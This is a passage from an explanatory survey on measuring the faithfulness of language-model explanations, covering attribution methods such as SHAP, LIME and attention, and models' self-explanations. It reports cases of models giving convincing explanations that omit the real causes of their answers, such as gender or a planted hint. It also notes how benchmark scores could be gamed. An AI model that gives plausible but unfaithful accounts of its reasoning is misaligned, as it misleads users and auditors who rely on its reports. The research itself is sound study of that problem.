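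Because texts with words removed are unfamiliar, a developer could also in principle train a model to treat them differently from whole texts, which would improve its scores without changing its behavior toward real users. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that measures that rely on removing words are easy to optimize for.

Scores can shift without any such intent. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) trained a model to predict which human rights articles a court case involved, with a training penalty meant to reduce stereotyping. The sufficiency of the explanations got worse in all five training runs, while prediction quality stayed the same. A penalty built from shuffled word pairs had the same effect. The deletion scores cannot show whether the model came to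 rely on evidence that was more spread out or only reacted differently to fragments of text.

### How far the measures disagree

Many explanations are sentences rather than sets of words, and researchers have devised other tests for them. Some tests insert a word into the question and, if the answer changes, check whether the explanation mentions that word. Others add a hint, such as a suggested answer, or damage the reasoning that a model wrote before answering. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) applies eight existing tests to the same 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task.

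On the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, 65% of explanations from Meta's Llama 2 7B counted as faithful under the word-insertion test, but only 1% did under the hint test. Part of this gap is to be expected, because the insertion test covered explanations written after the answer and the hint test covered reasoning written before it. But even among the tests of reasoning written before the answer, the figures ranged from 1% to 58%.

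On the same task, three tests scored 0% of GPT-2's reasoning as faithful and two scored 100% as faithful. GPT-2 hardly reacts to edits to its input, so its answers stayed the same. The hint test counts an unchanged answer as a pass, but a test that adds a mistake to the reasoning counts it as a failure, because the mistake should have changed the answer if the model used its reasoning. The scores therefore reflected the scoring rules more than anything specific to GPT-2's explanations.

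Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that all these tests measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs agree with each other. They regard this as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model could produce its answers and its explanations by separate processes. For example, the table program could also print a line after each sum, such as "7 + 5 is 12, so carry 1". The line would always agree with the sum, and changing the input would change both, even though the program never carries.

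Their own measure, CC-SHAP, compares how much each input word contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. They acknowledge that it too measures self-consistency. The table program would probably do well, since its sum and its printed line depend on the same two numbers.

Some newer tests examine the model's computation even less directly. For one component of its score, *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) has a model write five questions based on an explanation and then judge whether the explanation contains the answers. A detailed letter about an applicant's debts could easily pass, even if the bank had refused her because of her postcode. Another approach checks whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's answers, a property called simulatability. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) favors it partly because tests that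 insert random words produce unnatural text, the same objection raised against deletion. Sun (2026) covers several of these methods in a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, and concludes that no single measure is sufficient for all tasks and uses.

### Planting a reason to test the measures

A skeptic can argue that when measures disagree, we cannot find out which of them works, because validating a measure requires explanations we already know to be faithful. People cannot identify these by reading them, for the reasons Jacovi and Goldberg gave, and a second measure would itself need validating. Parcalabescu and Frank accept that they have no such ground truth and can only compare tests with one another, but even tests that all agree might share a mistake.

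Researchers can test a measure of faithfulness by building a case where they already know which explanation is faithful. Whoever writes the table program knows that it looks up sums and doesn't carry, so they can check whether the measure ranks the lookup explanation above the carrying one. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, do something similar with language models. They give one copy of a model the false fact that Berlin is the capital of France, and another copy the false fact that London is. Asked whether Paris is the capital, both copies should say no, but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital" is faithful for the first copy but not for the second.

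They assembled many such pairs and calculated how often each measure gave the faithful explanation the higher score. Guessing would be right half the time, for a result of 0.50. On simple factual questions, the measures for reasoning written before an answer produced these results on two models, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and Google's Gemma 2 9B:

| Measure | What researchers do | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
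| Filler tokens | Replace the reasoning with dots | 0.824 | 0.280 |
| Early answering | Cut the reasoning short | 0.752 | 0.416 |
| Paraphrasing | Reword the reasoning | 0.561 | 0.563 |
| CC-SHAP | Compare which input words matter for the reasoning and for the answer | 0.559 | 0.598 |
| Adding mistakes | Insert an error into the reasoning | 0.493 | 0.405 |

The filler test ranked the faithful explanation higher in about four pairs out of five for Qwen, but in fewer than three out of ten for Gemma. A researcher who validated the test only on Qwen would have been badly misled about Gemma. Across four tasks and both models, paraphrasing was the only measure that always scored above 0.50, the level expected from guessing, and the difference was statistically significant in only five of the eight comparisons. On questions that required several steps of reasoning, no measure did significantly better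 than guessing.

Some of the worst scores occur because a test gives only yes-or-no results. Two explanations with the same result are tied, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. The word-insertion test is scored this way, and it got 0.000 in every comparison. When Zaman and Srivastava scored early answering as yes or no, its score for Qwen on factual questions fell from 0.752 to 0.030. This is a practical argument for the graded scores that Jacovi and Goldberg wanted.

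The method also depends on whether the model used the planted fact. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava supplied the fact in the prompt, where what the model had learned in training could override it. They checked whether the model predicted the supposedly faithful explanation better than the other one. It nearly always did on factual questions, but did so less than half the time on a set of analogies about capital cities. The highest result in the main experiments, 0.939 for CC-SHAP with Gemma, comes from those analogies, so it is weak evidence for the measure.

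This reply to the skeptic gives better grounds for rejecting a measure than for trusting it. If a measure cannot tell Berlin from London when researchers have planted the difference, there is little reason to trust it on a loan application. Passing the test shows only that the measure detects which fact a model used. The planted facts don't reveal how the model got from that fact to the word "no", so the test could not show whether a measure can tell an adder from a lookup table.

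To know every intermediate value that a faithful explanation should contain, a researcher would have to build the steps into the model herself, for instance by setting the weights of a small network by hand so that it adds numbers by carrying digits. A skeptic could still object that such a network is tidier than a trained one, which might carry for some pairs of numbers and rely on memorized sums for others.

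## Explanations that score the words of the input

A simple way to explain a model's output is to score each word of the input by how much it contributed, and to color the words by score. These scores are called attributions. If a bank's model refuses a loan, the applicant might see "debts" in dark red and "employed since 2015" in pale green. The colors are easy to read, but their meaning depends on how the software calculated the scores.

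### From one output to a score per word

Attention shares add up to one across the words, so they can be read as scores. Many language models of the 2010s had a single attention layer that gave each word one share. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, each with its own shares, so using them as scores requires picking a head or combining several. Some of these heads attend to "Mary" and lower the logit for "Mary", while others raise it. Shares cannot be negative, so a heat map would color the name the same way in both cases.

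A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one number in the input changes by a tiny amount. A single backward pass through the model can calculate it for every number in every token's vector. To get one score per word, researchers can multiply each gradient by the matching number in the word's vector and add up the products. But a tiny change to a vector does not turn one word into another. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) similarly objects that gradients measure sensitivity to changes that do not match the size of the edits people have in mind.

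Gradients also miss an input's effect once the output has leveled off. Suppose an output equals x when x is below 1 and stays at 1 for higher values. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though setting x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients address this by averaging the gradient over small steps from a baseline, such as a vector of zeros, to the real input. The score is that average times the total change in the input. In this example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for half the path and 0 for the rest, so the score is 0.5 × 2 = 1. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the outputs at the real input and at the baseline.

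LIME needs no access to the model's internals. It makes many copies of the text with random words deleted, runs the model on each, and fits a simple sum of word scores to the results. The scores are the values w that minimize

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − w(0) − Σ w(i) · z(i))² + penalty

Here z is one copy of the text, z(i) is 1 if the copy contains word i and 0 if not, and f(z) is the model's output. The inner sum is over words and the outer sum is over copies. The weight π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the original, and the penalty keeps the number of scored words small.

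Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Applied to text, the method adds the words in every possible order and averages the change that each word makes when it arrives:

score(i) = Σ [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S and i) − v(S)], summed over all sets S of the other words

Here n is the number of words, |S| is the number of words in S, and v(S) is the output when only the words in S are present. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the words in which exactly the words in S come before word i. SHAP, a widely used method, approximates these values.

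### What two scores hide about "not good"

Suppose a model rates the sentiment of a text. It gives 0 to an empty text, −0.2 to "not", 0.8 to "good" and −0.7 to "not good". If "not" is added first, it changes the rating by −0.2, and "good" then changes it by −0.5. If "good" is added first, it changes the rating by 0.8, and "not" then changes it by −1.5. Each word's Shapley value is the average of its two changes, which is −0.85 for "not" and 0.15 for "good". The two values add up to −0.7, the difference between the ratings of "not good" and the empty text.

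A reader who sees a positive score for "good" will assume that the word made the rating more favorable. In this phrase, the word lowered the rating, which would have been −0.2 without it. The score of 0.15 averages that negative effect with a large positive effect in a text made up for the calculation.

The scores also don't show how the words interact. Separately, "not" is rated −0.2 and "good" 0.8, which add up to 0.6, but the phrase is rated −0.7. The difference of −1.3 is the interaction, and the Shapley formula gives half of it to each word. A second model might rate "not" at −0.85, "good" at 0.15 and the phrase at −0.7, with no interaction. Its Shapley values would be the same as the first model's, but deleting "good" from the phrase would raise the first model's rating to −0.2 and lower the second's to −0.85.

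In a fact-checking example from Sun, the name "Rodney" matters because it appears in both the claim and the evidence. Scoring each occurrence separately cannot capture that match, so some methods score pairs of words or passages instead.

Other methods give other numbers for the same phrase. The table assumes that LIME uses all four versions of the text and no penalty.

| Method | "not" | "good" |
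|---|---|---|
| Delete one word from the full phrase | −1.50 | −0.50 |
| Shapley values | −0.85 | 0.15 |
| LIME, all versions weighted equally | −0.85 | 0.15 |
| LIME, each deleted word halves a version's weight | −1.07 | −0.07 |

"Good" is positive in two rows and negative in the other two, although every calculation is correct. Deletion measures the word's effect in this phrase, Shapley values average its effect over phrases of every length, and LIME's score depends on a setting that the user may never see. With equal weights, LIME's sum also differs from each of the model's four ratings by 0.325. A user could tell from that error that no sum of word scores describes this model well, but colored text does not show the error.

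### The dispute over attention

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested attention in networks that read a text in both directions before a single attention layer weighs the words. They compared the ranking of words by attention with two other rankings, one from gradients and one from deleting each word in turn. Their measure of agreement is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, attention's agreement was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with deletion. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, its agreement with gradients was only 0.08 to 0.13. Gradients and deletion generally agreed better with each other than with attention.

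They also changed the attention shares while leaving the rest of the network alone. One review included the phrase "what a waste of time". The network put most of its attention on "waste" and gave the review a score of 0.01, which is clearly negative. The researchers found different shares that favored "was" and produced the same score. Shuffling the shares at random typically moved the output by 0.006. They argued that it would be misleading to present a heat map of either set of shares as the reason for the verdict.

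"Attention is not Explanation" suggests that attention and gradients disagree about which words matter because of processing before the attention layer. By then, the vector at "was" also holds information about the words around it, so a network can attend to "was" and still use information about "waste". The same mixing can happen in a transformer from the second layer on. In simpler networks that process each word separately, agreement between attention and gradients on the film reviews rose to about 0.65.

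Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that these experiments gave the researchers too much freedom. An average film review has 179 tokens, so many different weightings produce the same single number, and Jain and Wallace could choose new weights for every review. Attention also barely improved some of the networks. When Wiegreffe and Pinter forced a network to weigh all words equally, its F1 score, an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles. It fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706, when the task was to tell from hospital records whether patients had diabetes.

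As a stricter test, they successfully trained entire networks to imitate the original's predictions while using different attention. On film reviews, one imitator's predictions differed from the original's by 0.014 on average, while its attention differed by 0.405 on a scale with a maximum of about 0.69. But the original attention was more useful for guiding a simple network that sees each word in isolation. That network reached an F1 score of 0.905 with the original attention, 0.863 with equal attention to every word, and 0.700 with the attention of an imitator that differed even more from the original.

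Trained attention therefore does carry information about which words matter for a task. Wiegreffe and Pinter still concede that the imitators should concern anyone who wants attention to give the one faithful explanation of a prediction. But the imitators are weaker evidence against attention than they seem, since two models with the same outputs can work differently, as the adder and the table program do. The shuffling result is harder to explain away, because shuffling the attention shares within a single network hardly changed its output.

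Other researchers reached similar conclusions about importance. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) reports many cases in which even the highest attention share had little effect on the decision. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions the use of attention to find out which words mattered, when other methods exist for that purpose.

### Maps that barely change when the weights do

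Those other methods have also failed tests. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map of the pixels that affect its output should look very different from the trained network's map.

Maps made from plain gradients changed when the researchers randomized the network's layers. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map no matter how many layers they randomized. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a trained model.

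With integrated gradients, a bird in a picture remained visible in the map of scores after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers. But the ranking of the signed scores lost all correlation with the original ranking almost as soon as the top layers changed. The method multiplies gradients by the input, so the outline of the input shows up regardless of what the network computes. Someone who ignores the signs of the scores could therefore mistake a map of a random network for a real explanation.

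The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorized more than 95% of them. A handwritten 0 might be labeled 7, so a digit's shape no longer indicated its label. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted the digit's strokes, which looked sensible but did not show how the network had linked digits to labels.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that such results depend on the images used. If an image contains one digit on a blank background, a map has little else to highlight. When images contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps changed when the network was random, so the test images may partly explain the original failure. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, on images, every method it tested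 that leaves the gradients unmodified produces different maps when the weights are random.

Passing this kind of test shows only that a map depends on the model in some way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adds that people can manipulate such maps without changing the model's predictions.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) provides evidence against trusting a result because several methods agree on it. The researchers scored internal features of a language model instead of words, using SHAP, integrated gradients and two simpler methods. The methods' scores correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, but they agreed poorly with how the model's output changed when the researchers removed or strengthened the features. The methods may agree because of what they have in common, such as a reliance on gradients,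 rather than because of what the model does.

### What no complete and linear score can reveal

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a limit for every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

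Their theorem concerns questions such as whether a slightly higher income would help a loan applicant. Suppose income is the only input, and the model's predicted chance of approval is 0.2 at the baseline income and 0.6 at hers. Completeness requires the score for income to be the difference, 0.4. The score is the same whether the chance keeps rising beyond her income or peaks just below it, in which case a raise would hurt her. The proof generalizes this by constructing a model for any combination of score and behavior close to the applicant.

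No rule can therefore reliably determine from the score whether a raise would help. A rule's lowest success rate on any model for which a raise would help, plus its lowest on any model for which a raise would not, is at most 1 by the theorem. A coin toss also achieves a total of 1.

The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline includes values further away. It also assumes that the possible models include functions made of straight pieces, as neural networks of reasonable size do. If the model is known to be linear, the result does not apply and the usual methods work. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof would extend to inputs with more than a few distinct values. That would not cover a word that is either present or absent, but the two models of "not good" show that the problem can arise in that case too.

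A worst case can be rare, so they also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one of credit approvals. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images. They did not test text.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims that when inputs carry overlapping information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If income and rent nearly always rise together, one training run might produce a model that relies on income, and another an equally good model that relies on rent. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them, while a ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of them or has to leave the two inputs tied. This is more of a problem for a bank that wants its explanations to stay the same after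 retraining than for an applicant who wants to know what a particular model did.

### Long inputs and current language models

Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for ordinary prompts because the number of possible versions doubles with every word, so a twenty-word prompt has more than a million. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) describes several ways around a similar problem in computing interactions. For example, researchers can score units larger than tokens, or use a small model that approximates the large one's behavior around a single input.

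*SPEX* (2025) looks for the interactions between words that separate word scores miss. Earlier methods could handle inputs of about 20 parts, and SPEX handles about 1,000. It relies on most combinations of words having little joint effect, which lets it find the few important ones without testing them all. On long inputs, it reproduced the models' outputs up to 20% better than methods that score each part separately. For "not good", a method like SPEX could report as a single interaction the −1.3 that the Shapley values split between the two words.

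Many systems now answer from retrieved documents, and their users want to know which passage an answer came from. *ContextCite* (2024) applies an idea much like LIME's to whole passages or sentences. As *AttriBoT* (2024) describes the procedure, it has four steps:

1. The software draws random selections of passages to keep.
2. For each selection, it runs the model once and records how probable the original answer still is.
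3. It converts each probability p to log(p / (1 − p)), as if turning it back into a logit.
4. It fits a weighted sum that predicts these values from which passages are present, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. The remaining weights are the scores.

Removing several passages at once helps when two of them have the same meaning, like "dull" and "tedious" in the film review. A method that removes passages one at a time would score both near zero, but random selections sometimes leave out both, which shows that they matter. In tests with Meta's Llama 3 8B, a small number of runs was enough because few passages affected any one sentence. *AttriBoT* speeds up the simpler method of removing one passage at a time, partly by using a smaller model in place of the large one, but finds that smaller substitutes give less faithful scores.

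*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes two common tests of these scores. One, a version of comprehensiveness, removes the top-scoring passages. The other checks whether the scores predict the effects of other removals. Both use removal as the standard, which can be misleading if the model also learned the answer in training. If a model answers "Paris" and the document names Paris as the capital of France, deleting the passage may change nothing. A score near zero is then correct, because the answer did not depend on the passage. But the score cannot be used to tell whether the model read the answer there or recalled it, and a user who sees the passage cited might assume the model read it there.

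Scoring the words of the input is harder when a model writes out its reasoning, because the prompt can affect the answer through text the model has already written. Suppose a model reads that an applicant earns €34,000 and owes €17,000, writes "debts are 50% of income" and then refuses the loan. The refusal may depend directly on "50%" and only indirectly on the two amounts. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) scores how much each generated token depends on everything before it, then traces the influence back to the prompt. Its graph links pieces of text and contains none of the model's internal features. On two sets of questions, tested with Llama 3 8B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B, the method beat direct scoring in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. The tests measured how the outputs responded to changes in the input, so they are stronger evidence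 that the method identifies the right inputs than that it correctly traces how those inputs led to the answer.

### Where the scores are still useful

Someone who reads a 200-page contract with a chatbot's help mainly wants to know which clause to check. Passage scores work well for this because she can read the clause herself, and a wrong score wastes a few minutes of her time. Word scores can help a developer in a similar way. If the postcode in a loan application gets a high score, it may be influencing the model's decisions, and she can rerun old applications with other postcodes to see whether the decisions change.

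A low score does not prove that the postcode had no effect, because Bilodeau and colleagues show that an input can score zero and still affect the output. They recommend deciding what one wants to know and then running the model many times to test it. For a model with ten inputs whose output cannot change too abruptly, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would reveal whether a 5% change in an input moves the output by more than 1%. The test would give no false alarms and would succeed more than 90% of the time. That is a lot of computation for a large language model, though an auditor with one specific suspicion would need far fewer runs.

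Scores also cannot replace a direct check for discrimination. When El Kacemi and colleagues retrained their legal model to reduce stereotyping, the quality of its SHAP explanations changed but the differences in its predictions between demographic groups did not. They conclude that auditors have to measure fairness itself.

### A score is not a step

Even a perfect set of scores would omit most of a trace, because a decision node has inputs, content and an effect on later steps, while a score has only an input and an amount. An interaction score of −1.3 for "not good" shows that the words affect the output jointly, but not whether the model reverses the meaning of "good" or has memorized the phrase. Attention shares come from inside the model, but they show only where a head read from, not what it copied. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the general problem underspecification,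 meaning that many different mechanisms fit the same pattern of inputs and outputs.

The bank's decision tree tests income first and debts second. Suppose another bank's tree runs the same tests in the opposite order. The two trees produce the same decisions, so any method that depends only on inputs and outputs gives them the same scores. An applicant who earns €29,000 and owes €17,000 fails both tests. The first bank refuses her because of her income without checking her debts, while the second refuses her because of her debts without checking whether she earns €30,000.

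## Explanations the model gives of its own answer

A self-explanation is a model's own statement, in words, of why it gave an answer. People usually get one by asking a chatbot "Why?" Unlike word scores, a self-explanation can name steps and connect them, as in "Her debts are half her income, which is over the limit, so I refused the loan."

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) compares this with MYCIN, a medical expert system from the 1970s that could show users the rule it had applied. A language model has no written rule to show. When a user asks why, the software runs the model again on a longer text that includes the answer and the new question. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) points out that this later computation is not guaranteed to use the activations that led to the answer. The model could instead generate an explanation that only fits the answer.

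### Why training favors convincing explanations

A model first learns to explain answers from text that people wrote. This text contains plenty of reasons for refusing a loan, but it cannot describe the activations of a model that did not exist yet. The text also contains people's accounts of their own thoughts. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) notes that a model can therefore imitate introspection without doing any.

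Developers then usually train the model further on people's ratings of its responses. Suppose a model refuses a loan because of the style of the cover letter. One possible explanation cites the style, and another cites the applicant's debts, which are high. Raters can read the application and both explanations but cannot see the model's computation, so most would probably prefer the explanation about debts. Training then makes the model more likely to give explanations of that kind. A careful rater would mark down an invented debt figure but could not tell that a correct figure played no part in the refusal.

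### What a true report would require

Lindsey sets four conditions for what he calls introspective awareness. The model's description of its internal state has to be accurate, which rules out some of what models say about how they do arithmetic. The description must also depend on that state, so that a different state would have produced a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer is right, but it may say so only because developers trained it to. The dependence has to run through the model's activations and not through text it has already written, which anyone could read. Finally, the model has to represent the fact about itself internally before putting it into words. If a researcher steers a model toward "love" and asks what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and add "love" just because the steering made that word likely.

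The design of a transformer makes such a report possible to a limited extent. While the model writes its explanation, attention heads can use what earlier layers computed at the position where it chose its answer. But each head reads only the running sum at its own layer. In a 32-layer model, only heads in layers 31 and 32 at later positions can read a value that layer 30 adds at the answer's position, which leaves little computation for turning that value into words.

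People often fail to report the causes of their own behavior too. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites 1977 work by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who found that people often confabulate, or make up explanations without realizing it. For example, a shopper who takes a jar of jam because it is at eye level may say she prefers the brand.

The comparison with people is a good reason not to treat a fluent explanation as evidence of how an answer was produced. A person and a model can both produce a convincing explanation from general knowledge of why someone would make such a choice. But the comparison does not show that models confabulate for the same reasons as people, or as often. Models are also easier to test, because a researcher can ask the same question again with one word changed, when the model has no memory of the first attempt, and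 can inspect or alter every activation.

### Explanations that help someone predict the model

By the standard of simulatability, an explanation is good if it helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions, however the model came up with it. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues test this in four steps:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
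2. A second model, the predictor, reads the question, the answer and a related question. It predicts how the first model will answer the related question.
3. The predictor makes another prediction with the explanation as well.
4. The first model answers the related question, which shows whether the predictions were right.

They measure the benefit as a share of the possible improvement:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

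If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the normalized gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. The rise is divided by the room left for improvement, which is small when a model is already easy to predict, so a rise from 0.90 to 0.93 also gives a gain of 0.30. A gain of 1 means that the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative gain means that they made the predictions worse.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Six of the seven datasets consisted of records about people, such as heart patients or employees who might leave their jobs, and the two records in a pair differed in at most two features. The seventh contained moral dilemmas. Five models served as predictors.

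Every model's explanations helped on average. The normalized gain ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, whose explanations raised average accuracy from 70.4% to 81.2%. The gain was 34.7% for GPT-5.2 and 28.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. Randomness in the models' answers accounts for only part of the remaining errors. A predictor that always chose Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have reached a gain of 77.8%, compared with the actual 35.6%.

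Part of the benefit came from reducing one type of error, in which the predictors assumed too often that changing the question would change the answer. When the answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without the explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with it. An explanation might reduce this error just by making the original answer sound firm. The two predictors least prone to the error gained only about 5 percentage points in accuracy, while the other three gained 11 or 12.

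To find out whether it matters who writes the explanation, the researchers replaced each one with an explanation by a model from another family that had given the same answer. They used the three best models from each family, with these normalized gains:

| Model family | Own explanations | Explanations by other models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
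| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 emphasized her short time at the company, while Sonnet cited several factors, including her low salary and junior position. The two models disagreed about a similar employee with more education and a longer tenure. All five predictors correctly predicted a model's answer about this second employee when they had read that model's explanation of its first answer, and were wrong when they had read the other model's explanation.

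Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. The advantage is small but consistent, at 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Explanations from another model that had given the same answer produced 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of what a predictor learns from a self-explanation would also appear in another capable model's explanation.

### The swapped-genders dilemma

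The researchers call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors were wrong after reading it, although some might have been wrong without it too. They list the share of highly misleading explanations for ten models. It was 15.1% and 12.9% for the two smallest and between 5.8% and 8.8% for the other eight.

One case involved a car that would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. It explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the genders were swapped, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

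The stated principle would have kept the car going straight both times, so it cannot have determined both answers. It may still be a reasonable justification for the first one, and a person who read only that answer would have had no reason to doubt it. Each answer was a single sample, so the example doesn't show how often GPT-5.2 would switch answers.

### A false explanation can score well

An explanation can improve predictions of a model's answers without describing the computation behind them. The loan program described earlier refuses every applicant from one postcode, but its letters cite high debts. It refused 100 of 1,000 past applicants, so someone who predicted that it would grant every loan would be right 900 times. If she read the letters and predicted a refusal for everyone with high debts, she would be right 980 times. The normalized gain would be 0.08 / 0.10 = 0.80, more than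 twice the highest average for any model in the study, even though the explanation is false.

Mayne and colleagues take their pairs from real records, which avoids describing impossible patients but preserves coincidences like the one between debts and the postcode. Their score is therefore evidence about behavior on a particular set of related questions, but not about the steps between question and answer. For example, if the table program printed its lines about carrying, they would help a reader predict every sum even though they are false.

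A true explanation can also score badly. An accurate account of the heads that copy "Mary" would have a gain of zero for a reader who already expected the model to write "Mary".

### What self-explanations leave out

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) changed one part of a question at a time. In one example, they asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman with different strengths. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

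In the main experiments, GPT-4o listed the concepts in each question and wrote versions with one concept removed or altered. The experiments then compared how far changing each concept shifted the tested model's answers with how often the model's explanations cited that concept as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two, so it is high if the explanations mostly cite the concepts that affect the answers.

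On questions designed to reveal social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On medical exam questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, respectively. These scores are uncertain because each task had only 30 questions, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. But the individual cases show omissions that an average would not reveal.

Matton and colleagues gave GPT-4o a question about a rich man checking an oven and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, and asked which of them was generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined, explaining that the men's behavior was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help. The behavior was still just as ambiguous, so ambiguity cannot have been the whole reason for the original answer. Matton and colleagues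 suspect that safety training makes the model refuse to choose when a question mentions social identity.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Mayne and colleagues that, when models predicted people's incomes, changes in race, sex or age did not make highly misleading explanations more common. The results probably differ because the studies used different questions. On the moral dilemmas, the average normalized gain was only 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. Mayne and colleagues also tested two models on the bias questions that Matton and colleagues used, and found gains of 9.4% and 2.9%. Self-explanations therefore seem least informative on the subjects where an auditor might most want to know the model's reasons.

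When an explanation omits a cause of the answer, the omission alone doesn't show whether the computation that produced the explanation had access to that cause. Eftekharizadeh investigated this by adding to each question a sentence claiming that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. In three small models, this raised the share of answers that matched the supposed expert's by 64 to 68 percentage points. When the models explained their answers afterwards, three of the four he tested attributed the answer to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

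He then looked for the expert's choice inside the models while they explained themselves. In one model he found a direction in the activations that closely tracked which option the expert had named, and changing the activations along it had a clear effect. But a direction built the same way from scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of that effect, so most of the effect didn't depend on what the expert had said. One model passed one of his tests, but the edits he compared there differed in size. He concludes that access to the cause is "not established", which leaves open that a model could use it without mentioning it.

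### Predicting oneself

People know that they are hungry without watching themselves eat. Philosophers call this privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses the hunger example to explain that researchers look for reports from language models that depend on something an outside observer cannot know.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations. It predicted this behavior more accurately than a second model trained on records of it, which suggests that the first model used information that was not in the records. Singh and colleagues note that the first model could also have worked out its answer to the hypothetical question and then described that answer. A model could do this without being able to identify why it gives that answer.

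*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises another possibility, that differences between two models can make each better at predicting itself. Its experiments compared models' answers about whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

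*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett and colleagues, 2025) describes a result closer to giving reasons. Models were trained to make choices using particular weights for different attributes, and could then report those weights accurately. Since the weights were random, a model could not have guessed them from what people usually care about. Singh and colleagues credit the experiment with strong controls, but the models may have been recalling a learned fact about themselves. If so, a model that had learned to weigh income twice as heavily as debts might report that weighting even when its decision was based on something else.

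A model's report about itself can easily be mistaken for introspection when it is based on outside information. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) argue that a model's account of its creative writing is not introspection, but they accept a model's correct inference of its own temperature setting as a minimal case. *In-Context Neurofeedback* cites the reply that a different model can infer the temperature just as well from the same prompt and text.

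### Planting a thought

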